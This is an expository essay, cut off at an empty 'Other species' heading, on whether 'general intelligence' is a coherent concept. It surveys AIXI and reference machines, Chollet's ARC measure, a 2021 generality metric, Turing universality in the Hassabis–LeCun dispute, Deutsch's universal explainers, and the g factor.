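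Leike and Hutter prove that without such a limit the ranking can come out almost any way. In one proof, they define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight and all other computable environments the remaining 1%. The machine can still run every program, so it is a legitimate choice. Under this weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

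Another proof keeps the test fixed and changes the agent's reference machine, which AIXI uses to judge which environment it is probably in. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives zero reward for ever once the agent breaks it. Leike and Hutter choose a reference machine that gives this environment about half of the weight and everything else a much smaller share. As long as AIXI obeys, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no punishment, so no observation can lower its belief in the threat. With suitable numbers, AIXI is 99% sure that disobeying would end all its reward, so it expects less than 0.01 from disobeying. It will therefore keep to the rule for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

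If the rule is a terrible one, an AIXI with this "dogmatic prior" scores close to the lowest possible value on an ordinary reference machine. But if we use the dogmatic machine to do the scoring, an agent that follows the rule gets as close as we like to the top intelligence score, even if the rule is to do nothing.

Prediction avoids this problem because a predictor sees the next symbol whether or not its guess was right, so the evidence eventually corrects a bad prior. An agent sees the results of only the actions it takes. If its prior keeps it from trying an action, it never gets the evidence that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can help, but an agent that explores enough to perform nearly optimally in the long run has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

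Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller looked for a stable way to weight all universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. We could instead require short translators to and from some ordinary machine, but then we would have to choose the ordinary machine. The requirement may also be too weak. By their figures, with a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs depends on the length of the rule, and "do nothing" is very short. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

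### Testing agents on random programs

Experiments can partly answer whether ordinary-looking machines give sensible rankings. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine is based on BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands. They generate programs by choosing symbols at random and use each program as an environment. Any particular short program is more likely to be generated than any particular long one, so the sampling itself weights the environments.

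They had to make several compromises. They discarded programs that ran for too long, since there is no general way to tell whether a program will stop, and they added a command that produces random symbols so that environments could involve chance. They also ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. One acted at random, and another chose whichever action had produced the highest average reward, ignoring what it observed. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The sixth, MC-AIXI, is a practical approximation to AIXI. When the agents had 100,000 steps in each environment, their scores followed the order the researchers expected, with the random agent at the bottom and MC-AIXI at the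 top. With less time to learn, MC-AIXI fell relative to the others, which kept their order. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or swapping the order in which it delivered observations and rewards, made no qualitative difference.

These results show that a simple reference machine can give a sensible ranking without being rigged to do so. They are weak evidence that most such machines would agree, because the changes were small variations on one design. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have only one data point, though they are somewhat encouraged that it was the first machine they tried. The agents were also easy to rank in advance, whereas the choice of reference machine matters most when the order is disputed, as it is between people and AI systems.

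Legg and Veness mention one comparison of that kind, a related test in which other researchers put people and algorithms into small abstract environments with three, six or nine possible states. The people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms. Many short programs fit that description too. Legg and Veness themselves found the environments incomprehensible once the BF programs reached 30 symbols.

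They explain that choosing a reference machine is in effect choosing a subject matter. A language built around lists makes problems about lists more likely, just as one built around logical rules makes logic puzzles more likely. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would produce environments more like the world people live in. The more of the real world we build into the machine, the more the measure reflects that world rather than simplicity in general.

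### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from human intelligence. He ties intelligence to a scope, meaning a range of tasks, whereas his 2017 essay tied it to one specific problem. He treats generality as a matter of degree and separates intelligence from skill. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, and that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle anything else.

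His measure is therefore about how efficiently a system gains skill. In words, the formula is:

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [value × skill × Σ (probability of curriculum × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

- Value is the importance that whoever defines the measure attaches to the task. Chollet says openly that it is subjective.
- Skill is the level of performance that counts as good enough at that task.
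- A curriculum is a sequence of training situations, responses and feedback. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a learner that often fails to get there loses marks.
- Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system before training. If the shortest good program for the task has 100 bits, and someone who had the untrained system to work from would need only 80 more, priors are 0.2.
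- Experience is the amount of relevant and new information the system receives during training, as a share of the same 100 bits. A repeated lesson adds nothing for a system that learned it the first time, but it does count for one that had not.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains unexplained by the untrained system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

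Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. The rule "true if greater than zero" fits both and is very short, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A program that stored the two earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, even though it is longer. If the simplest rule that fits past data always worked on future data, the task would have no generalisation difficulty, and success at it would add nothing to the score.

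Suppose a task has a value and skill level of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and two learners reach the required skill every time. Both begin with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.4. The faster learner scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 for the task, and the slower one scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. A program that came with 99% of the solution built in would score about 0.01, because almost nothing would be left for it to generalise, and Deep Blue would score badly by this standard even at chess.

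The formula still depends on a reference machine. Three of its terms are based on Kolmogorov complexity, which no one can compute exactly, and Chollet assumes a fixed universal machine. But a person, rather than the machine, determines which tasks matter by setting the scope and the task values.

### Human priors and the ARC tasks

Chollet ties the measure to humans for two reasons. First, he thinks tasks relevant to people are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. Second, a fair comparison needs test-takers that start from similar knowledge. Measuring everything a system knows at the outset would be impractical, so he recommends listing the priors a test assumes and comparing only systems that have roughly those priors. People cannot put aside the knowledge they are born with, so the list has to begin with that knowledge.

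For the list, he turns to Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology. It says that people are born with four kinds of assumption about the world:

- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has basic geometry, such as distance, direction, and inside and outside.

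Many other animals share these assumptions. Chollet accepts that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

He gives an example of how much such priors can matter. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a flat map, a task that resembles ordinary navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow, going to the farthest remaining point each time. The programs needed to describe the two tasks are almost equally short, so a measure based on simplicity would give the tasks similar weights.

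The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet introduced along with the measure, applies these ideas. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, the rule is that every shape falls until it hits something. Solving it requires treating the shapes as objects that stop on contact, but no language, arithmetic lessons or knowledge of cats and dogs.

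ARC is designed to hold some of the formula's terms roughly constant rather than to calculate the formula. It limits experience by giving only a handful of example pairs, limits useful priors by avoiding learned symbols, and maintains generalisation difficulty by using new rules in the test tasks. These controls fail if a developer trains a system on huge numbers of similar puzzles, because the training gives the system extra priors and its score is no longer comparable with a person's. Chollet says that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, but they cannot be identified from their scores alone.

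Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without a human point of view, and calls a human frame of reference "necessary". He takes only the scope of tasks from humans, which is not quite the same as defining generality as whatever humans have. He sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is the upper limit, so a machine could turn out to be more intelligent than people on the tasks people care about.

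### Generality as evenness across difficulty

Two systems can each solve half of a test in very different ways, and a generality metric from 2021 distinguishes between them. It arranges tasks by difficulty and plots the share that a system solves at each level. The area under that curve is the system's capability, which reflects the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The system's generality depends on the shape of the curve, and is highest when the system solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond.

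Take a set of word puzzles and number puzzles, half of each at every level of difficulty from 0 to 10. Ann solves every puzzle up to level 5 and none above it. Ben solves every number puzzle up to level 10 and no word puzzles, so he solves half at every level. Both have a capability of 5. The metric distinguishes them by a quantity called spread:

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability))

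The puzzles Ann solves have an average difficulty of 2.5, so her spread is √(5 × (5 − 5)) = 0. Those Ben solves have an average difficulty of 5, so his spread is √(5 × (10 − 5)) = 5. Generality is 1 divided by spread, so Ben's is 0.2 and Ann's is infinite. To avoid infinities, a rescaled version runs from −1 to 1, with Ann at 1 and Ben at 0. Someone who solved only the puzzles above level 5 would get −1.

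The metric can be calculated for one individual without comparing that individual to a population. It detected the gap in Ben's ability without using information about which puzzles were about words. But it does not show the cause of an uneven record, because a person who solved a random half of the puzzles at each level would get the same result as Ben. And if the test had contained only number puzzles, Ben would have looked perfectly general.

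The metric has been applied to people, animals and AI systems. When 496 people tried a set of mazes, their average rescaled generality was 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, which means they had more trouble with the easier mazes than with the harder ones. Generality and capability were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03). In a test of continuing or completing letter series, 48 people averaged 0.45, and the more capable people tended to be more general. Two programs built to look for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability on the same test but were less general than most people, because they solved some hard series built on such steps and missed easy ones of other types.

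In a test of recognising distorted pictures, humans scored higher for both capability and generality than macaques and six artificial neural networks. On the easiest pictures, humans and macaques did consistently well, but none of the networks did. In another test, ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 they had already met. Their generality was low because the number of smells to remember made little difference to their success, which suggests that memory load was a poor measure of difficulty for them.

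The machines were more general than people in the small abstract environments where people had done no better than Q-learning. All the AI systems date from 2021 or earlier, so the results do not cover current models. They do show that humans can look more general than machines on one set of tasks and less general on another.

Difficulty also has to be defined. The researchers scored 419 computer programs that sort iris flowers into three species, using two definitions of difficulty. Under the first, a flower is difficult if the flowers most similar to it belong to other species. Under the second, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many questions to classify it. The most capable program was a neural network under the first definition and a much simpler statistical method under the second, and the most general program also changed.

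### Incoherent, or relative to a weighting?

Each of these measures leaves something for a person to choose:

| Measure | What counts for most | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Environments that short programs describe | The reference machine |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Valued tasks that a system learns from little | The scope, the task values and the required skill |
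| The 2021 generality metric | Solving everything up to a level of difficulty | The set of tasks and the scale of difficulty |

A notion can require such a choice and still be coherent. A passenger sits on a train travelling at 100 km/h, and a cyclist rides beside the track in the same direction at 30 km/h. The passenger is faster relative to the ground. Relative to the train, the passenger is at rest and the cyclist is moving backwards at 70 km/h, so the cyclist is faster. Speed is still a coherent notion even though the ranking depends on the frame of reference. Similarly, the ranking of agents A and B can reverse under a different reference machine without contradiction, and we can say "A is more general than B" as long as we also say under which weighting.

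The comparison with speed is imperfect, however. We can convert a velocity measured from the ground into one measured from the train if we know how the train is moving. But to convert a generality score to a new weighting, we need the agent's result on every task, which the score does not contain. Others can therefore apply a different weighting only if researchers report the result on each task as well as the total.

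Ranking agents across all computable environments requires a weighting. Without one, we could rank one agent above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens. Suppose two agents behave identically up to some point and then choose different actions. Some environment leads both to that point, then gives one agent full reward forever and the other none, and another environment does the reverse. Neither agent therefore does at least as well as the other in every environment.

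Some weightings are better than others. Some evidence supports weighting by simplicity, since Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets are highly compressible. A human scope makes sense if the question is whether a machine could take over human work. The weighting that makes "do nothing" score as highly intelligent has neither kind of support, because its designers chose the agent they wanted to win and then built the weighting to favor it. A weighting chosen before anyone looks at the agents is much harder to abuse in this way.

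Some rankings also depend less on the weighting than others. Deep Blue does badly on universal intelligence because it fails in nearly every environment except chess, and badly on skill-acquisition efficiency because its developers supplied the skill. On a broad set of puzzles it would have a gap like Ben's, only far larger. The measures agree less about people. Legg and Hutter think some algorithms might outscore humans, Chollet takes human tasks as the scope, and the 2021 metric gives different results on different tests. The claims that humans are general or specialised therefore mean little until the speaker adds a weighting.

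A weighting can also fail in practice if scores under it do not predict success on new tasks. Chollet wants the designers of a benchmark to check statistically whether success on it correlates with success on a range of real-world tasks. Two weightings could each pass this check for a different range of tasks, and each would then be the right one to use for its own range.

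## The ability to compute or learn anything in principle

A generality score depends on how someone weights the tasks, but a system that could learn every task a computer can carry out would do well under any weighting. Hassabis used "general" in roughly this sense when he replied to LeCun. His argument draws on a theory of computation that began with a model of a clerk calculating with an unlimited supply of paper.

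### A clerk with unlimited paper

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing (1936) wanted to define what such a person could work out by following rules, so in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* he broke the job into the smallest steps he could find. The person looks at a few symbols on squared paper while in a certain "state of mind". The symbols and the state of mind together determine the next step, which is to change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and possibly to enter a new state of mind.

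A Turing machine works the same way. It has a finite number of internal states, a table of rules, and a tape divided into squares, which Turing called "the analogue of paper". At each step, the machine reads the symbol on one square. The table then gives the symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and the next state. Turing's first example has only four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

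Turing assumed that the clerk can take in only so much at once, since nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He also assumed that the clerk has only finitely many states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. Paper makes up for both limits, because the clerk can compare long numbers figure by figure and can write down more symbols instead of holding a more complicated state of mind. A clerk who left a good enough note after every step could even forget the whole job each time and still finish it.

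Turing then described a single machine that can compute anything the others can. If its tape begins with a coded copy of another machine's table of rules, it looks them up and follows them. A machine that can do this for any other machine is called "Turing-universal". A person who can follow written rules is universal in the same way, provided they never run out of paper.

Without paper, the clerk is not universal. Suppose someone reads out a run of zeros and then a run of ones, and the clerk has to say whether the runs are equally long. If the clerk has 1,000 states of mind, then among runs of 1 to 1,001 zeros, at least two, say 400 and 700, must lead to the same state. If 400 ones follow, the clerk will give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers will be wrong. A clerk with paper can make a mark for each zero and cross out a mark for each one, which takes only a few states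 of mind however long the runs are. A brain has far more than 1,000 states, but the number is still finite, so the same proof applies with larger numbers.

### Hassabis's argument

The reply to LeCun, as The Decoder quotes it, comes to this:

1. A Turing machine can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.
2. Human brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data) are approximately Turing machines.
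3. A system that can learn anything computable in principle is general. (Hassabis does not state this premise.)
4. So brains and foundation models are general.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. If so, a computer could do whatever a brain does. Hassabis's argument requires a brain to be able to do whatever a computer does, which is the converse and easy to confuse with Deutsch's claim. The best evidence for the converse is that a clerk who can follow a table of rules can imitate any computer with a pencil and unlimited paper. A brain without the paper cannot, so the converse is false of a brain on its own.

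Commenters under the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* disagree about whether humans can be called even "approximately" universal. One objects that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which no human has. Another answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That seems a fair defence, since a computation that finishes uses only a finite amount of memory, but it attributes universality to the person and the added memory together.

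### Running a program and finding one

Being able to run any program does not imply being able to learn any task. If Magnus Carlsen had the complete code of a chess engine on paper, he could play as well as the engine by following the code exactly, without understanding any of the moves. But if the engine's computer performs a billion simple steps a second and he performs one a second, he would need almost 32 years to do one second of its work.

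A learner has to find a program that fits its examples, which is harder than running code it is given. Hassabis's first premise is about learning, and taken literally it is false. For any learner that is itself a computer program and always makes a prediction, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol is the opposite of what the learner predicts after seeing the earlier ones. The learner is wrong every time, however much data it sees, and a coin toss would do better. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can print it by running the learner and reversing its guesses. So no computer program can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction can learn them all, but only because it is not a computer program.

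A weaker version of the premise is true. Suppose a program of at most 100 bits generates the data and produces each symbol within some fixed time. There are fewer than 2^101 such programs. A learner can run them all for the permitted time, predict whatever the majority predict, and discard those that turn out wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes in total. None of these programs can generate the sequence that defeats this learner, because generating it means running the learner, which takes longer than the permitted time.

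Raising the limit on program length or running time enlarges the class, with no fixed ceiling. Hassabis could therefore say that a learner with enough resources can master any computable task whose program is not too long or too slow. That ability is still very broad, but it belongs to a method that searches through every program, and Turing's theorem does not imply that brains or foundation models learn this way.

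### How long it would take

The learner that makes at most 100 mistakes is unusable in practice. Even if it could run 10^18 programs a second, it would need about 80,000 years to make its first prediction, and allowing programs one bit longer would double that time.

Deutsch himself raises a similar case in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He says there are many travelling salesman problems that people could not solve in the age of the universe. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Ten towns allow 181,440 round trips, which a computer can check in an instant. Thirty towns allow about 4.4 × 10^30, and checking them all at a billion a second would take roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe.

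Cleverer methods handle thirty towns easily. But if the distances can be anything, every known method that guarantees the shortest trip takes time that grows exponentially with the number of towns in the worst case. If each extra town doubles the work, even a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more towns in the same time.

Turing-universality sets no limit on how long a machine may take to solve a problem, so a machine that needs a second and one that needs longer than the universe will last can both be universal.

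### Universality is too common

Very simple systems are universal too. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, which all change together. A 0 becomes a copy of the cell to its right. A 1 stays as it is unless both its neighbours are 1, in which case it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, four successive rows might read:

00010
00110
01110
11010

In 2004, the computer scientist Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule is universal. With a long enough row and the right starting pattern, it can carry out any computation, including those of a chess engine.

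In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that a large language model is also universal, without further training, if it can read from and write to an outside memory. This supports Hassabis's claim about foundation models, but in the same way that the clerk supports his claim about brains, because the model applies the rules and the memory takes the place of the paper.

If universality made a system generally intelligent, Rule 110 would be generally intelligent. Nobody in the dispute believes that, so the third premise must be rejected, at least if "can learn" means only "could run the right program". Universality is also not a useful sense of "general", because it does not come in degrees and does not predict success on new tasks.

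People can defend general intelligence without appealing to Turing universality. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that human intelligence is "not universal" and judges generality by how much a system can learn. It gives the example of Alice and Beth, who move to a new town. Alice memorises the way to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been, avoid traffic, or even plan the streets of another town. Both women are Turing-universal if they have enough paper, so universality cannot explain the difference between them.

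The same page compares Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers, with the algorithms behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. Variants of those algorithms also learned to play excellent chess and Atari games. The page includes the caveat that it has no formal theory of what makes one learner more general than another.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's claim is stronger than Hassabis's and avoids the problem with Rule 110. He holds that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone could explain. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he reserves "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believes that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. For example, someone watching another person cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what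 each action is for. In his view, adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses is not enough, because that never produces a new one.

He argues that brains are universal hardware and differ from other computers only in speed and memory, which technology can increase. On his account, the program makes someone a person. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he describes the function that distinguishes human brains as qualitatively different from all others. Rule 110 is therefore not a counterexample, because it has the universal hardware but lacks the program.

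*The Beginning of Infinity*, the book that the forum post quotes, gives Deutsch's main argument. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, much as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people could not understand something even with that help, he argues, the world would not be explicable, and believing in such things is tantamount to believing in the supernatural.

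The second half of the dilemma overlooks the possibility that something is explicable to another kind of mind but not to ours, just as quantum theory is explicable to us but not to chimpanzees. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees do not create explanations at all, and that a mind which can create any explanation can eventually create all of them. He calls this a jump to universality. But he says in the same book that he only "tentatively" assumes that there are no further levels between such a mind and a universal explainer. His answer depends mostly on that assumption, which, unlike the universality of computers, has not been proved. One commenter points out that it would also be hard to refute by example, because people could not think of an explanation that was beyond them.

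Another commenter thinks a small child could learn every operation of simple logic, and so lack no computational step, but still be unable to follow what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for semiconductors. This shows that having all the steps is different from understanding, and Deutsch accepts that difference. The example does not show a permanent limit, since the commenter expects that the same child could follow the explanation with some effort by early high school.

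As a harder case, Patel cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could. He argued that a problem affecting so many people must lie in their software rather than their hardware, and that to explain quantum computing they would have to learn much of a culture as well as the subject. He compared them to a friend who will never speak Mandarin because he does not want to enough to learn it. The answer is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any failure can be attributed to a lack of the right software or of the wish to acquire it.

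Being a universal explainer is also a poor predictor of what someone will achieve. Deutsch himself says that people had the necessary brains for hundreds of thousands of years in which a typical generation invented nothing. He blames cultures that trained children never to deviate.

### Finite memory, time and attention

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people have "finite memory, finite time, and finite attention", and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They argue partly from the number of possible functions, but their argument about planning, which means finding a series of actions that leads to a goal, is better. Standard planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, and planning under uncertainty has similar difficulties. A specialist that deals with only some environments and goals can avoid the worst cases by using the structure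 of those environments and goals.

A defender has a good answer about memory, which is that paper and computers can extend it almost without limit. Whether paper can count as part of the mind is a further question. This answer is not available to someone whose claim is about the unaided brain.

Time limits machines as well as people. The worst-case results also apply to the superhuman specialists that Goldfeder and colleagues want to build, and they do not show that the problems people actually meet are worst cases. A general planner could also recognise what kind of problem it faces and use the specialist's shortcut. Learning the shortcut and recognising when to use it may take a lot of time and computation, but that is no reason to expect the planner to fail.

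Attention is the hardest of the three to answer. Turing's clerk copes with limited attention by looking at one piece after another, which only takes more time when the rules are already known. Finding a new explanation may require holding several ideas in mind together, and no theorem about computation shows that considering them one after another can replace that. People can take in more at once by giving a complicated thing a short name, much as Turing noted that readers treat a whole word as a single symbol. How far that can go depends on human learners, and the mathematics of universal machines does not settle it.

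## The general factor in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern is very well established, and the g factor is a statistical summary of it. Many researchers have taken g to reflect a general faculty in the brain, but the pattern is weak evidence for such a faculty.

### Extracting a factor

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no tendency to do so. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

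A made-up table for four tests shows how a factor can be extracted from such numbers. In the mental rotation test, people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different sides, and in the digit span test, they repeat a list of digits from memory.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
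| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Suppose that a single factor lies behind all four tests and that they have nothing else in common. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. We can then work backwards. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and rotation, and dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and rotation, leaves the square of vocabulary's loading:

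0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for rotation and 0.5 for digit span, and these four numbers reproduce the whole table.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in that test (the spread of people's scores) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%. Their average, 43.5%, is typical for people. Ilić and Gignac give a range of 40 to 50%, and Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, give about 40%. The rest of the variance, usually more than half, has other sources.

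Some researchers instead report the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most of their total variance. Its share of the variance is higher because it also includes variation specific to single tests. For the table above, that share would be 57%.

Real tables never fit a single factor this neatly. Two tests of word knowledge, for example, usually correlate more than their loadings on g predict. Psychologists now mostly describe a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. But g does not depend much on which tests researchers pick. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that g strongly predicts educational attainment and job performance.

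### Rival explanations of the same table

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers proposed processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) or a particular network in the brain. If one such property caused the correlations, it should account for most of g, and changing it should shift scores on every test. Serpico and Frixione report that researchers have linked IQ to many properties, including processing speed, brain size and the brain's use of glucose. But the links are often weak and many have failed to replicate, so nobody has found a single property that explains the correlations.

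In 1916, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small processes, and being good at one is unrelated to being good at another. The vocabulary test draws on 64 of them at random, arithmetic on 49, rotation on 36 and digit span on 25, and a person's score is the sum of the processes used. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 31.4 processes on average. Dividing that by √(64 × 49) = 56 gives a correlation of 0.56, which matches the table, as do the other five correlations. Factor analysis would produce a g that accounts for 43.5% of the variance, even though these minds have no general ability.

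Thomson's account predicts that tests correlate more strongly when they share more processes. This prediction is hard to check, which is partly why the account has survived. Nobody can list the processes, and a defender can explain almost any positive correlation by assuming the right amount of overlap.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes mathematics lessons easier to follow. Suppose each of two abilities ends up at its own natural limit plus a quarter of the other ability's level. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from child to child, the abilities will still correlate at 0.47.

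Mutualism makes two testable predictions. The first is that people with a high level of one ability should improve faster in others. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found support for this in 2017 in a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25. Participants with better vocabularies tended to make larger later gains in reasoning, and better reasoning likewise went with larger later gains in vocabulary. The second prediction is that correlations between abilities should be weak in young children and strengthen with age. Gignac tested this in 2014 and found that g was about equally strong from age two and a half to ninety. Mutualism could still be right if the abilities become linked very early, but that leaves little time for the process to work.

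Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, resembles Thomson's account but is more specific about where the overlap lies. In this theory, each test uses specialised processes, such as those for words or shapes, and draws on a limited set of executive processes that control attention and working memory. A weak executive process is a bottleneck that limits performance on many tests, however good the specialised processes are. Tests that rely heavily on attention and working memory should therefore have the highest loadings on g. Correlations should also be stronger among people with low scores, because the bottleneck limits them more often.

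Both predictions fit the evidence. Ilić and Gignac note that much research has found that reasoning about unfamiliar problems is the best indicator of g, and Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations between tests are highest in groups with low IQ. But psychologists knew both facts before 2016, so these facts support the theory less than a new finding would.

All four accounts can explain a table like the one above, but only the first includes a single general ability. We therefore cannot tell from a strong g factor which account is correct.

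### Differences between people

A more basic problem is that g describes only differences between people, so it cannot show that people have a general faculty. If everybody's score on every test rose by 20 points, g would not change.

A strong general factor can occur in a group with very narrow abilities. If a hundred identical pocket calculators had batteries at different levels of charge, and the weaker ones often failed at every kind of calculation, their scores on addition, percentages and square roots would correlate almost perfectly. The general factor would be far stronger than in people, but the calculators could only do arithmetic.

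A general factor can also be absent among people who are each more broadly capable than almost anyone alive. Suppose ten people are equally good at the same ten fields, all at a professional standard, and each then spends a further year on a different field. Their scores in any two fields will now have a correlation of about −0.11, so there is no general factor.

The g factor therefore has little bearing on the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis, which is about how much humans can learn. A g score measures how well someone does on these tests compared with other people. We can't infer from it how many kinds of problem people can handle, or whether they do so with one general learner or many specialised parts.

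### Strength and the football quotient

It can still be useful to say that one person is more intelligent than another, even if we give up the idea of a general faculty. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this view in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing intelligence with physical strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" summarises many claims about boxing, lifting weights, gripping things and so on. We use one word because these abilities usually go together. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength, Alexander says, people could fairly argue for dropping the word.

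He then compares the correlation between scores on the verbal and mathematical sections of the SAT, an American college entrance test, with the correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. The first is 0.72 and the second is 0.76. If 0.76 is high enough for "strength" to be a useful concept, it is hard to see why 0.72 should be too low for "intelligence".

This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is incoherent because it bundles different abilities, and it does not require a general faculty. Nobody looks for an organ of strength. Alexander explains the correlations between the strength of different muscles by health, age, hormones and exercise. He explains intelligence by a similar mix of causes, including education, nutrition, practice at taking tests, genes, and brain size, which he says correlates with intelligence at only about 0.2. He also accepts that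 the concept has limits, and that there may be no objective answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, or Einstein smarter than Beethoven.

But the SAT is a favourable example, since both sections are written tests that depend on reading. A correlation of 0.72 means the two sets of scores share about half their variance. At the human average of 0.45 to 0.50, two tests share a quarter or less, so "intelligence" is a rougher summary of the full range of mental tests than of the SAT.

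A reader who replied to Alexander proposed a "football quotient", the sum of a person's scores on dribbling, shooting and other skills. The total would reflect real differences between players and would probably even help predict who is good at basketball. Yet two players could have the same total because one is tall and good at headers while the other is fast and bad at defending. The total is useful even though there is no football faculty for it to measure.

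The reply also describes adding a hypothetical written exam on the rules. Among American adults, the written and physical scores would probably correlate, because people who play tend to learn the rules. GPT-4, OpenAI's main language model at the time, might score in the top 1% on the written part but could not take the physical part at all. A trained monkey could do the physical part but not the written one. According to the reply, nearly all people have the same basic equipment, including sight, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, while AI systems may lack any of these. A correlation among people may therefore disappear in a group that includes machines or other animals.

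### Other species

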